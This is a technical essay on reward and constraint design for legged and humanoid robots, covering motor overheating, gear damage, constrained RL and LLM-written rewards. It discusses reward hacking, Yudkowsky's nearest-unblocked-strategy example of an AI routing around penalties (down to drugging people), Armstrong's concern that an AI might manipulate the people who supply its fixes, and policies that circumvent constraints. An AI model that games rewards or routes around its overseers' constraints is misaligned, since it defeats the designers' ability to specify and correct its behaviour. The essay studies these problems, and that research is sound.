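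A motor produces less torque when its battery voltage drops. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small humanoid robots using simulated motors that always delivered the requested torque. The learned behavior was so sensitive to battery charge that the real robots could play for only 5 to 10 minutes per charge. Their hip joints also came loose over time and needed regular maintenance. This kind of wear builds up over far more steps than one episode contains, and a simulated robot normally starts every episode with no wear.

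### Why a torque limit does not prevent overheating

Most of the waste heat in a robot's motor comes from its copper windings and grows with the square of the torque. If T is the motor's temperature, τ its torque and C its heat capacity, a simplified model is

C · dT/dt = kτ² − g(T − T_room),

where k is the heating per unit of squared torque and g is the heat the motor sheds per degree above room temperature. For the Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured k at 0.494 watts per squared newton-meter and estimated C at 421 joules per degree. Their figure of 20 degrees for 10 watts implies that g is about 0.5 watts per degree. Since k and g are almost the same number, the motor eventually settles at roughly

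T = T_room + average of τ²,

with temperature in degrees Celsius and torque in newton-meters. (The knee motors have extra gearing, so their numbers differ.)

Suppose the torque limit is 15 newton-meters and the room is at 26 °C. A gait that needs a constant 6 newton-meters from a motor has an average squared torque of 36, and heats the motor to 26 + 36 = 62 °C. Another gait needs 12 newton-meters half the time and none the other half. Its average torque is also 6, but its average squared torque is 72, so it would eventually heat the motor to 98 °C. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C, which the second gait reaches after 25 minutes, even though its torque never exceeds 12 newton-meters.

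The designer could lower the torque limit until the robot could safely apply that much torque constantly. In this example the limit would be about 7.7 newton-meters, so the robot could never apply 12, even for a single high step. A limit on the average squared torque would prevent overheating and still allow brief peaks.

The real motor would get somewhat hotter than this, partly because the resistance of copper rises by about 24 percent between 25 and 86 °C. Friction and electronics add more heat.

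Limiting the total heat of all the motors doesn't keep each one from overheating either. Suppose four motors each have an average squared torque of 36. If the robot changes its gait so that one motor averages 72 and the others 24, the total is still 144, but that one motor overheats. Ségas and colleagues point out that the robot shuts down as soon as any single motor is too hot, whereas an energy penalty depends only on the sum.

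### Constraints as Terminations

Torque limits are still useful, since too much torque can damage a motor directly. The method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), trains a policy to respect such limits by making each violation reduce all the reward that follows. The policy maximizes the expected value of

Σ r_t · Π γ(1 − δ),

where the product runs over all steps up to t, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the probability that future reward ends at a given step. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation. Only the reward that training counts gets smaller.

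The probability depends on the size of the worst violation:

δ = max over i of p_i · min(c_i / m_i, 1).

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it doesn't; m_i is a moving average of the largest recent excess; and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. For example, if a joint applies 3.6 newton-meters against a limit of 3, its excess is 0.6. With m = 1.2 and p = 0.25, δ is 0.125, so all reward from that step on shrinks by an eighth. After ten such steps in a row, which take a fifth of a second at 50 steps per second, later reward is reduced to 26 percent of its original value.

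This heavily penalizes long violations but does not forbid them. In the example, a one-step violation is still worthwhile if it raises the remaining reward by more than 14 percent. Because δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, a robot that already exceeds its torque limit can exceed another limit by a smaller proportion without further penalty. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative, because ending negative rewards early could be an advantage.

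Chane-Sane and colleagues found that stricter versions of CaT failed. When any violation ended all future reward, the policy learned nothing, perhaps because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Setting every p_i to 1 also failed, so they used 1 only for foot force and for collisions of the knees or body, and raised the other values from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, CaT policies exceeded the torque limit in at least one joint 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for an established constrained method. The CaT policies also earned more reward.

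They then tested the policies on the real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-meters. One version rewarded the robot for following speed commands, and the other made following them a further constraint. Each version had 40 attempts per obstacle, spread over four training runs. "Over limit" is the share of time that at least one joint exceeded 3 newton-meters.

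| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Over limit | Speed as constraint: success | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forward | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

These are low rates for a robot climbing a platform about as high as its own body. But the first version's rate on the sideways stairs may be low partly because the robot often did not step onto them.

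Adding constraints can increase the load on the motors. The researchers normally switched off their posture rules, such as keeping the body level, on rough ground. In a third version that left these rules on, the robot succeeded in only 34.4 percent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7 percent of the time, about seven times as often as the first version. A likely reason is that keeping the body level while climbing takes more force from the legs.

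Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the policy with a limit of 50 newtons on each foot, but they don't report foot forces, motor temperature or gear wear on the real robot. The share of time that torque exceeded its limit also doesn't show how large the excess was, and one large peak may be enough to break a gear.

Ranking gaits by how often a motor exceeds its torque limit can put them in the wrong order for heat. A motor that applies a steady 2.9 newton-meters never exceeds the limit, and its average squared torque is 8.4. A motor that applies 1 newton-meter 99 percent of the time and 3.5 newton-meters the rest exceeds the limit 1 percent of the time, but its average squared torque is only 1.1. The first motor produces more than seven times as much heat.

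Enforcing the torque limit perfectly would not prevent a steady load of 2.9 newton-meters, which is within the limit at every step. In *RAYEN*, Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023) build limits into the network itself by shortening only the outputs that would fall outside the allowed set. They report that a policy for a real four-legged robot kept to its actuator limits.

### Broken knee gears in soccer robots

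The Google DeepMind soccer robots are the clearest case of broken hardware. Each is a Robotis OP3, which is 51 centimeters tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motors. The policy learned in simulation to walk, kick, get up after a fall and play one-on-one soccer. Haarnoja and colleagues found that very dynamic gaits and kicks often put too much stress on the knees when a foot hit the ground or the ball, which broke gears.

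The researchers responded by adding a penalty on torque peaks at the knees. The paper's main description defines the penalty as the part of the simulated load above 5 newton-meters, added up over time, while its list of rewards defines it more simply as the size of the knee torque. The resulting policies rarely broke knee gears and still scored and defended well.

An ordinary torque limit would have missed the problem, because the policy could stay within the motor's limit at every moment and still break the gears. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton-meters and the penalty starts at 5, so the peaks that triggered it had to come mostly from impacts. For example, if the ground pushes on a foot with 100 newtons along a line that passes 10 centimeters from the knee, the load on the knee is 10 newton-meters, more than twice what the motor can produce.

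This evidence is anecdotal. The researchers don't report how many gears broke before or after the change, and they calculated the loads in simulation instead of measuring them on the robot. They compared the final policy with the robot's scripted controllers only on performance, not on damage. The learned policy walked at 0.57 meters per second, compared with 0.20 for the scripted gait, and with a run-up it kicked the ball 34 percent faster. A robot walking almost three times as fast will usually hit the ground harder under any controller. To separate the effect of training from the demands of the task, someone would have to count failures for a learned and a scripted controller at the same speed.

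If the final policies, trained with the knee penalty, could play well without often breaking gears, some of the earlier stress was probably unnecessary for playing soccer. The reward encouraged forward speed, and apart from the knee penalty, no term in the published list discourages hard impacts. Before the penalty was added, training had nothing to protect the knees, as the omitted-attributes theorem would suggest. But the experiment doesn't show that training pushed the impacts as high as the robot could make them.

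### Walking until a motor shuts down

Heat is much better documented than broken gears, because many robots have temperature sensors in their motors. Three studies from 2026 compared an ordinary learned policy with a heat-aware one on real four-legged robots. The third, *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), used a Unitree A1, as did Wan and colleagues. The table shows how long each robot walked.

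| Study | Robot and payload | Ground | Ordinary policy | Heat-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, 5 kg | Flat | 19 min | 174 min |
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, none | Factory circuit with stairs | 111 min | 193 min |
| Qian and colleagues | A1, 3 kg | Flat | About 7 min | Over 26 min |
| Wan and colleagues | A1, 3 kg | Mixed | About 5 min | Over 13 min |

The ordinary policies all stopped because a motor overheated. In the first three rows, the heat-aware robot walked until its battery was empty.

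On flat ground, both robots in each comparison followed the same speed command with the same payload, so the task didn't require the extra heat that the ordinary policy produced. Ségas and colleagues measured an average electrical power of 244 watts for their ordinary policy and 142 for the heat-aware one. The ordinary policy was tested on the cooler day, so room temperature doesn't explain the difference. Their study reports only one run per policy in each setting, but a ninefold difference in walking time is too large to attribute to ordinary variation. Qian and colleagues worked outdoors and could not start both robots at the same motor temperature, so their comparison is less exact.

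Some of the heat comes from the robot's design. Unitree's own controller also overheated the Go2, after about two hours without a payload in a room at 27 °C. Better cooling is one alternative. Ségas and colleagues mention a humanoid with liquid-cooled leg motors that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, but liquid cooling adds weight and uses power.

The gaits differed mainly in posture. The ordinary Go2 policy walked in a crouch, while the heat-aware policy walked on straighter legs. Crouching moves the knee farther from the line of force, so the knee needs more torque to carry the same load. If a leg carries 100 newtons and the knee is 5 centimeters from that line, the knee needs 5 newton-meters of torque. At 7 centimeters it needs 7 newton-meters, and the heat almost doubles because it rises with the square of the torque.

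The designers' reward may have encouraged the crouch. Ordinary rewards often penalize any deviation from a target body height, and Ségas and colleagues removed this term when they trained the heat-aware policy. They also removed two terms meant to reduce the joints' power use or make it more even. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so a bent leg that holds a load without moving uses none, although its motors still heat up. The power terms therefore gave some protection against heat, but not against the heat produced by holding a load still.

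### How training can take heat into account

Qian and colleagues gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and penalized it when a hot motor kept getting hotter. The penalty applies the control barrier condition to temperature,

dT/dt ≤ γ_T(T_max − T),

where T_max is 60 °C and γ_T is a positive constant. Here the condition works as a penalty during training, not as a filter. The researchers also started many simulated robots with hot motors, since the motors would not heat up enough within one episode.

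Wan and colleagues saw a drawback in such a policy, which may move cautiously even when the motors are cool. They first trained an ordinary walking policy and froze it, then trained a second network to add corrections to its commands. The second network's training included a heat penalty that becomes strong only above about 50 °C. It also included a small penalty on the corrections, so a cool robot should keep its normal gait.

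Ségas and colleagues did without temperature inputs. Their method predicts the temperatures that the motors would reach if the robot kept walking in the same way:

1. It keeps a running average, over about one second, of each joint's squared torque and speed.
2. It enters these averages into a heat model of the robot and solves 13 linear equations for the final temperatures of the 12 motors and the body.
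3. It rescales each motor's temperature so that 40 °C or below becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1.
4. It combines the 12 values x into a penalty, (Σ x²⁰ / 12)^(1/20), which depends mostly on the largest.

If one motor is on course to reach 80 °C and the other 11 to reach 40 °C, the combined value is 0.88, while a plain average would be 0.08. The policy therefore can't offset one hot motor by keeping the others cool. The heat model's typical error was below 1 °C on test runs that were not used to fit it.

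The researchers made two design choices to keep the policy from lowering the penalty without the intended benefit. Their heat model assumes that air cools the robot more when it moves faster. They entered the commanded speed instead of the actual speed to prevent what they call "reward hacking", presumably because the policy could otherwise have lowered its predicted temperature by walking faster than commanded. They also decided not to penalize differences between motor temperatures, because a policy could reduce those differences by heating the cool motors.

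A strong penalty on squared torque may provide most of the benefit of the full heat model. In simulation with a 5-kilogram payload, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C under the ordinary policy, 80 °C with the squared-torque penalty, and 72 °C with the heat-aware reward. Ségas and colleagues did not test the squared-torque penalty on the real robot, so the comparison between 19 and 174 minutes is with a fairly weak alternative to the heat-aware policy. Both remedies also made the simulated robot follow its speed commands less closely on stairs, by 18 to 19 percent for the heat-aware policy.

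### Foot forces and the grip of a robot hand

A gait that keeps the motors cooler may not reduce wear on the rest of the leg. Qian and colleagues compared the forces on the feet in simulation, because such forces are hard to measure on a real robot. The heat-aware gait needed less joint torque than the ordinary gait, but its peak vertical forces were similar and it took more steps per minute. Metal fatigue depends on both the number and size of load cycles. If the same pattern holds on the real robot, the heat-aware gait could make other parts of the leg wear out sooner, though the researchers didn't test this.

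Designers can limit foot force directly. Stępień and colleagues did this with CaT when they trained a simulated humanoid and the Solo-12 to imitate recorded motions. They report that the limit made the policies gentler and the motions smoother. The limit also carried over when they trained a second policy to direct the first toward a new task.

That task was to touch a point in space with a hand or foot. Its reward was e^(−10D), where D is the distance to the point in meters, so the robot earns 0.37 at 10 centimeters and 1 at the point itself. If the point lies on the surface of an object, a light touch and a hard push earn the same reward, so only other constraints can protect the joints.

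When a robot hand grips an object without moving, its motors do no mechanical work, so a penalty on mechanical power is zero however hard the hand squeezes. The motor windings still produce heat in proportion to the square of the torque. If the reward depends only on not dropping the object, a policy can grip 50 percent harder than necessary without losing any reward, and the motors then produce 2.25 times as much heat.

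## Repeated penalty fixes and the nearest unblocked strategy

One added penalty prevented most of the broken knee gears in the soccer robots, but designers often have to fix one problem, train again, find another problem and add another fix. According to the nearest unblocked strategy hypothesis, this can go on indefinitely, because an optimizer that can no longer use one behavior moves to the most similar behavior that is still allowed. In the most detailed published record of robot designers' repeated fixes, however, most of the rounds went into finding the right weights rather than blocking new versions of a banned behavior.

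### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. If an optimizer ranks a behavior X highest and its designer adds a penalty P to rule it out, the best remaining option may be X′, the behavior most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. X′ probably scores well for the same reasons X did.

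His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's garbage. As it becomes more capable, its best plan is to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and the best plan becomes giving them cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and the best plan becomes giving them a new drug that isn't on the list. After further fixes, the plan is to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to administer it, then to run an ad campaign for it.

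In round i, the AI has objective U_i, and its best available option, X_i, is something the programmers don't want. They add a penalty P_i, which gives a new objective U_{i+1}, and the behavior looks acceptable. Then the AI gains new options, and the best of these under U_{i+1} is very similar to X_i but falls just outside what P_i penalizes.

The argument has three premises. First, the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking a behavior X leaves the reason for X in place. Second, there are too many possible behaviors for anyone to list all the relevant neighbors of X. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, since we can check every square and confirm that none works almost like the center. Third, the designer can't state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless fixes because the rules define a win exactly.

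Suppose a robot's reward depends only on speed. Sliding on its knees earns 10, sliding on its shins 9.7, sliding on its belly 9.3, and walking 9. If the designer penalizes knee contact, the robot slides on its shins. The designer has to penalize shin and belly contact too before the robot walks. If the designer later fits stronger motors and hopping earns 9.5, the robot hops. A rule that only the feet may touch the ground would have replaced the three penalties, but it would not have prevented the hopping.

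The optimizer in this example always picks the best remaining option, which is not necessarily the nearest one. The best option is also the nearest when reward changes gradually from one behavior to the next. For example, banning travel through a disc moves the shortest path only as far as the disc's rim. But if hopping had been possible from the start and had earned 9.9, banning knee contact would have produced hopping, which looks nothing like sliding. The change in behavior is also likely to be small if the designer continues training the existing policy, whereas starting again from a random network may produce something quite different.

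Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he mostly agreed but drew a different conclusion. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes some quantity while ad hoc penalties rule out bad solutions, because that approach looked doomed to him. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will search for a maximum over a rich space of options at all. They were discussing very capable AI, but many of today's robots learn to walk well from this kind of reward, which combines a task term with a list of penalties.

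### Learning the intent behind a list of fixes

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that a robot treat the fixes as examples to generalize from. In his illustration, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so the designer forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one and, after the next fix, a red one. The robot should work out what the fixes have in common and stop breaking vases before the designer has to forbid every color.

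This works if the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, just as "only the feet may touch the ground" is simpler than a list of body parts. Armstrong hoped, more ambitiously, that enough examples would let an AI infer restrictions quite unlike any of them. He also asked whether the AI might learn to manipulate the people who supply the fixes.

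*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes a related idea by treating the reward as evidence of the designer's true objective. Designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind, so the robot shouldn't take it literally in a situation they never considered, such as a new type of terrain. Instead, it should infer which objectives could have led the designer to write that reward, and act cautiously where those objectives conflict. In the paper's tests, this reduced harmful side effects of badly specified rewards.

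Designers can also search for missing cases before the robot is in use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for environments likely to expose a flaw in the current reward, so that the designer can revise it. With simulated designers, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment, which a designer testing only crowded roads would have missed, was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

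### How walking rewards became long lists

If the hypothesis applies to robot training, new problems should keep appearing, and each should usually resemble the one the designer just fixed. A reward that works should also fail again when the robot gains new options, for example from a larger network, longer training or stronger motors.

Rewards for walking robots have many terms. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) counted the terms in five earlier papers on four-legged robots and found between 6 (Lee and colleagues, 2020) and 14 (Choi and colleagues, 2023). Different groups wrote these papers for different tasks, so the increase doesn't show one reward growing through repeated fixes.

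Kim and colleagues also assembled a typical list of 12 reward terms from two of these papers. Only one term rewards the robot for doing its task. Five others protect the hardware or smooth the motion, and the remaining six concern style, such as how high the feet rise. Kim and colleagues say that designing and tuning such a reward often takes months.

Papers sometimes explain why a reward term was included. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), a four-legged robot earns reward for hitting targets with its feet. Another term rewards it for keeping its feet on targets it has already hit, because it might otherwise move them off immediately. This term looks like a response to a neighboring behavior, in which the robot taps each target and leaves, since that still counts as a hit. But a designer could add such a term either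 after seeing the problem or in anticipation of it, and readers couldn't tell which from the final list of terms.

Lists of reward terms can also grow by copying. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent improved a walking policy over successive waves of experiments, using a reward built from terms it took from publicly available code and tuned. A copied term may address a problem that the new robot never had, so the length of a list is a poor measure of how many failures its designer saw.

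Papers rarely report these failures. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published policies. They suspect that the designers had noticed any such loopholes during tuning and changed the reward to remove them. The published record therefore can't show how often a fix led to a similar problem.

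### Nine rounds of tuning

Kim and colleagues published an unusually complete log of their fixes. They first trained a simulated legged robot with two reward terms, one for moving forward and one for using little torque. The robot touched the ground with parts of its body other than its feet, let its feet slip and didn't trot as intended. They fixed these problems in order with penalties, then started over and fixed them with constraints. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

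| Round | Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 1 | Body-contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalty 2 | Body-contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 3 | Body-contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
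| Penalty 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraint 1 | Body-contact limit 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Constraint 2 | Slip limit 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
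| Constraint 3 | Gait limit 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

This sequence of fixes is not much like the one in Yudkowsky's story. All three problems were present at the start, so no fix created the next problem. In five of the nine penalty rounds, the researchers learned only that the weight was too small. In another, the weight was so large that the robot got worse at its task. The researchers noted that the last gait penalty slightly increased slipping compared with round 7. That is a trade-off between two terms the designer already had, whereas the hypothesis is about behaviors the designer left out.

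The closest thing to a neighboring behavior appeared in round 2, when foot slip more than doubled, from 0.96 to 2.10 meters per second, as body contact nearly disappeared. Perhaps the robot had been bracing itself with its shins and now slid on its feet instead. But in round 3, under an even heavier penalty on body contact, slip fell back to 1.23, so the jump may have been chance.

The comparison between nine rounds and three favors constraints partly because of how the researchers ran it. They usually multiplied a weight by 100 when it proved too small, and an engineer with a better first guess would have needed fewer rounds. The constraints still had an advantage, because a designer who wants the feet to slip at no more than 0.1 meters per second can enter that number directly, while a suitable penalty weight depends on everything else in the reward.

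### Constraints in place of most penalties

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues reduced the reward to three terms, which rewarded following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They moved everything else into 11 constraints. Some constraints limit how often something bad happens, such as a joint leaving its allowed range, and others limit the average of a physical quantity, such as foot slip.

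The same three reward terms worked in simulation for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and the researchers changed only the weight for torque. Constraints removed much of the tuning, but the researchers still adjusted some of them by hand. Foot clearance, for instance, depends on the robot's size, and they set the range of Atlas's hips after watching videos of it walking.

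The policies controlled two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, in tests on stairs, slippery slopes and piles of loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025.

This seems to conflict with the theorem that the best policy uses its whole allowance. The explanation is in the training objective, which contains a logarithmic barrier for each constraint. With one constraint, the policy maximizes

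J_r + log(d − J_c)/t,

where t is a positive number that the designer chooses. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost J_c approaches d, so the policy loses reward before it reaches the limit. If each extra unit of cost brings s units of reward, the best policy leaves

d − J_c = 1/(ts)

of its allowance unused. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, s is 4/30 and d is 25. With t = 1 the best cost is 17.5, and with t = 100 it is 24.925. A larger t therefore brings back the behavior that the theorem describes.

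Kim and colleagues varied t in simulations of the Raibo robot. They also tried P3O, an algorithm that penalizes cost only when it exceeds the limit.

| Training | Joints out of range (limit 0.025) | Unwanted body motion (limit 0.35) | Foot slip (limit 0.20 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, t = 10 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Barrier, t = 100 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Barrier, t = 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
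| P3O | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Under P3O, the robot ended exactly at all three limits. With the barrier at t = 100, it kept some distance from each. The robot, task and limits were the same, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a policy's distance from its limits depends on the training rule. The policy trained with the barrier at t = 100 also earned slightly more reward than the P3O policy, used less torque and crossed difficult terrain better. At t = 10, the margins were so large that the robot followed its commands less well.

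A constraint can also be broader than a penalty on one observed failure. Kim and colleagues' rule on body contact allows the feet to touch the ground and counts any other contact as a violation, including contact between two parts of the robot, so it covers knees, shins and belly without naming them. Yudkowsky similarly recommends defining what an advanced AI is allowed to do instead of adding to a list of what is forbidden. But the contact rule doesn't protect against other kinds of failure, and none of the 11 constraints limits motor temperature or the force of a foot's impact, although the torque term in the reward discourages some of the heating.

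### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Reward designers usually train a policy, watch what it does and change the reward until the behavior looks right. For eight of the self-driving papers, the researchers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of 24 surveyed practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

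A reward can produce good driving in these tests and still have serious flaws. Knox and colleagues compared how each published reward scores a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could do the calculation for nine rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

If a car earns 1 point per 100 meters on a 10-kilometer trip and loses 10 points for a crash, crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while staying parked earns 0. A designer who notices this might raise the penalty to 60, so that the crash earns −10. But driving would still earn more on average than staying parked for any policy that completes more than one trip in 11. The penalty would have to be about a million points for driving and staying parked to break even at one crash in 10,000 trips.

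None of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, although one was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. They acknowledge that a very large crash penalty could teach an unskilled policy never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

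A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can also fit it too closely to the conditions in which it was tested. Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid world containing food and water. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer assigns a reward to each combination of hunger and thirst.

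In one study, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to design a reward and choose a training algorithm. 83 percent of the submitted rewards made the intended behavior optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant, for example, gave 0.5 points for each step in which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. In the smaller of the two grids, the closest food is 3 steps from the water, and an agent that leaves the water has a 73 percent chance of reaching it without getting thirsty. The farthest food is 9 steps away, and the chance falls to 39 percent. With this reward, the optimal policy when the food is 9 steps away is to stay hungry. Most participants had judged how good each state was by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

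Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate computer experiments, the ranking of rewards under one algorithm or setting was usually a poor predictor of their ranking under another.

These were mostly students working on a toy problem, so the percentages don't apply to robotics teams. The results still show how a reward can pass its designer's tests and then fail after a small change to the task or the algorithm. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which is another such change.

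### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have automated much of this loop. In Eureka, the best-known system, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each one, scores the policies on the task, and gives the results to the model, which revises the best reward. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to a success rate of 89 percent and the worst to 0 percent.

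The original Eureka was not designed for real robots. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) points out that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Selecting rewards by score therefore favors those without safety terms. An engineer could add safety terms to the winning reward afterwards, but would have to write them by hand and might upset the balance with the other terms.

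Ma and colleagues instead prompt the language model for safety terms from the start, with instructions about stability and smooth motion. They then test the resulting policy under different physical conditions, such as various levels of friction, and the model uses the results to choose ranges for domain randomization.

On a real Unitree Go1, policies trained this way walked 34 percent faster and 20 percent farther than policies trained with a human-designed reward and randomization. Another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes at a time. These results show that the policies transferred well, but speed and distance don't measure the load on motors or gears. DrEureka still selects the reward with the highest task score. If several proposed rewards contain safety terms and the one with the weakest terms lets the robot move fastest, the selection favors that one.

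Later systems have not eliminated the tuning. According to *MAPL* (2026), language models have a poor grasp of numerical reward values, and the rewards they produce still need repeated revision and a lot of manual work. MAPL instead has the language model compare pairs of robot motions on several objectives, and learns a reward from those comparisons.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses language models to propose rules about how a walking motion should unfold over time. It then uses recorded expert motions to set the numbers in these rules and discard rules that the experts consistently break. Like Armstrong's proposal, this approach infers a restriction from examples, but it uses examples of good behavior instead of a list of failures. The researchers have tested it only in simulation.

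The broadest comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at the University of Edinburgh and at Anthropic. They tested six published methods on simulated tasks and found diminishing returns from additional rounds. They think this is probably because later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms rather than make larger changes. This resembles the log of nine rounds more than a growing list of loopholes.

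But a designer can fix only the problems that the evaluation reveals. In a task where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, a policy that earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's reward pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that contact force is hard to see on video. An automated system that judges the robot from images could also miss it and so fail to add a penalty.

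Two of the researchers also rated how natural the motions looked. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand that earned similar rewards by hopping backward or rocking in place. This showed that the benchmark's reward allowed strange motions, so they weren't just an accident of training. Most people would agree that hopping backward isn't a normal walk, but with only two raters, the study can't establish how common unnatural motions are.

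### Where fixes stop, and what reopens them

Many robot reward functions stop needing new terms after a limited number have been added. Kim and colleagues' log ends with an acceptable trot, and robots trained with about ten reward terms have walked over rough ground outdoors. One reason may be that Yudkowsky's premises hold only partly for a walking robot. It has perhaps 12 joints and four feet, so an engineer can list most of the ways it can touch the ground. Its options also stay much the same when the robot, network and simulator don't change.

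Some of this stability may reflect what designers look for. A team that tests speed and falls will stop adding reward terms when the robot is fast and stays upright, even if a motor is slowly overheating. The problem may also be outside the reward, such as in the rule that decides when a robot moves on to harder terrain. A new reward term doesn't correct that rule. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for the same kind of flaw in this rule and other parts of humanoid training.

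Kim and colleagues tuned a 12-term reward for the robot Raibo, including a penalty that kept its joints near a normal posture. When they used the same reward to train Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs, the penalty was too weak. The joints moved far from the normal posture, and the robot followed its commands poorly. With three reward terms and the constraints, Anymal C followed commands about as well as Raibo did, without manual retuning. On Raibo, the 12-term reward had given more accurate tracking than the three-term version with constraints, but the difference nearly vanished when both used the same formula for the tracking reward.

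On Anymal C, the original problem returned because the robot had changed. The policy had not learned a new behavior just outside the penalty. The traffic simulation by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt is still better evidence that greater capability can cause problems, but its reward was flawed from the start, and nobody had fixed it for small networks before training larger ones.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a walking reward that its designers consider finished and training new policies on it with larger networks, longer runs and stronger simulated motors. They would then check whether each behavior that the penalties had removed came back or was replaced by something similar. They would need the discarded versions of the reward as well as the final one to know what each term was meant to prevent.

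## Do real robots work against their constraints, or are the constraints incomplete?

A robot that earns more reward by doing something its designer meant to prevent may be doing so for one of two reasons. In misspecification, the reward, cost or constraint left out part of what the designer wanted, and training produced the most rewarding behavior that was still allowed. In adversarial circumvention, the policy represents the constraint as an obstacle and selects a behavior because it defeats that obstacle. For policies trained in advance and then frozen, the evidence from physical robots fits misspecification, though few of the tests could have detected circumvention. Robots that plan while they run, or take directions from a language model, have more ways to get around a constraint.

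### The same behavior from two causes

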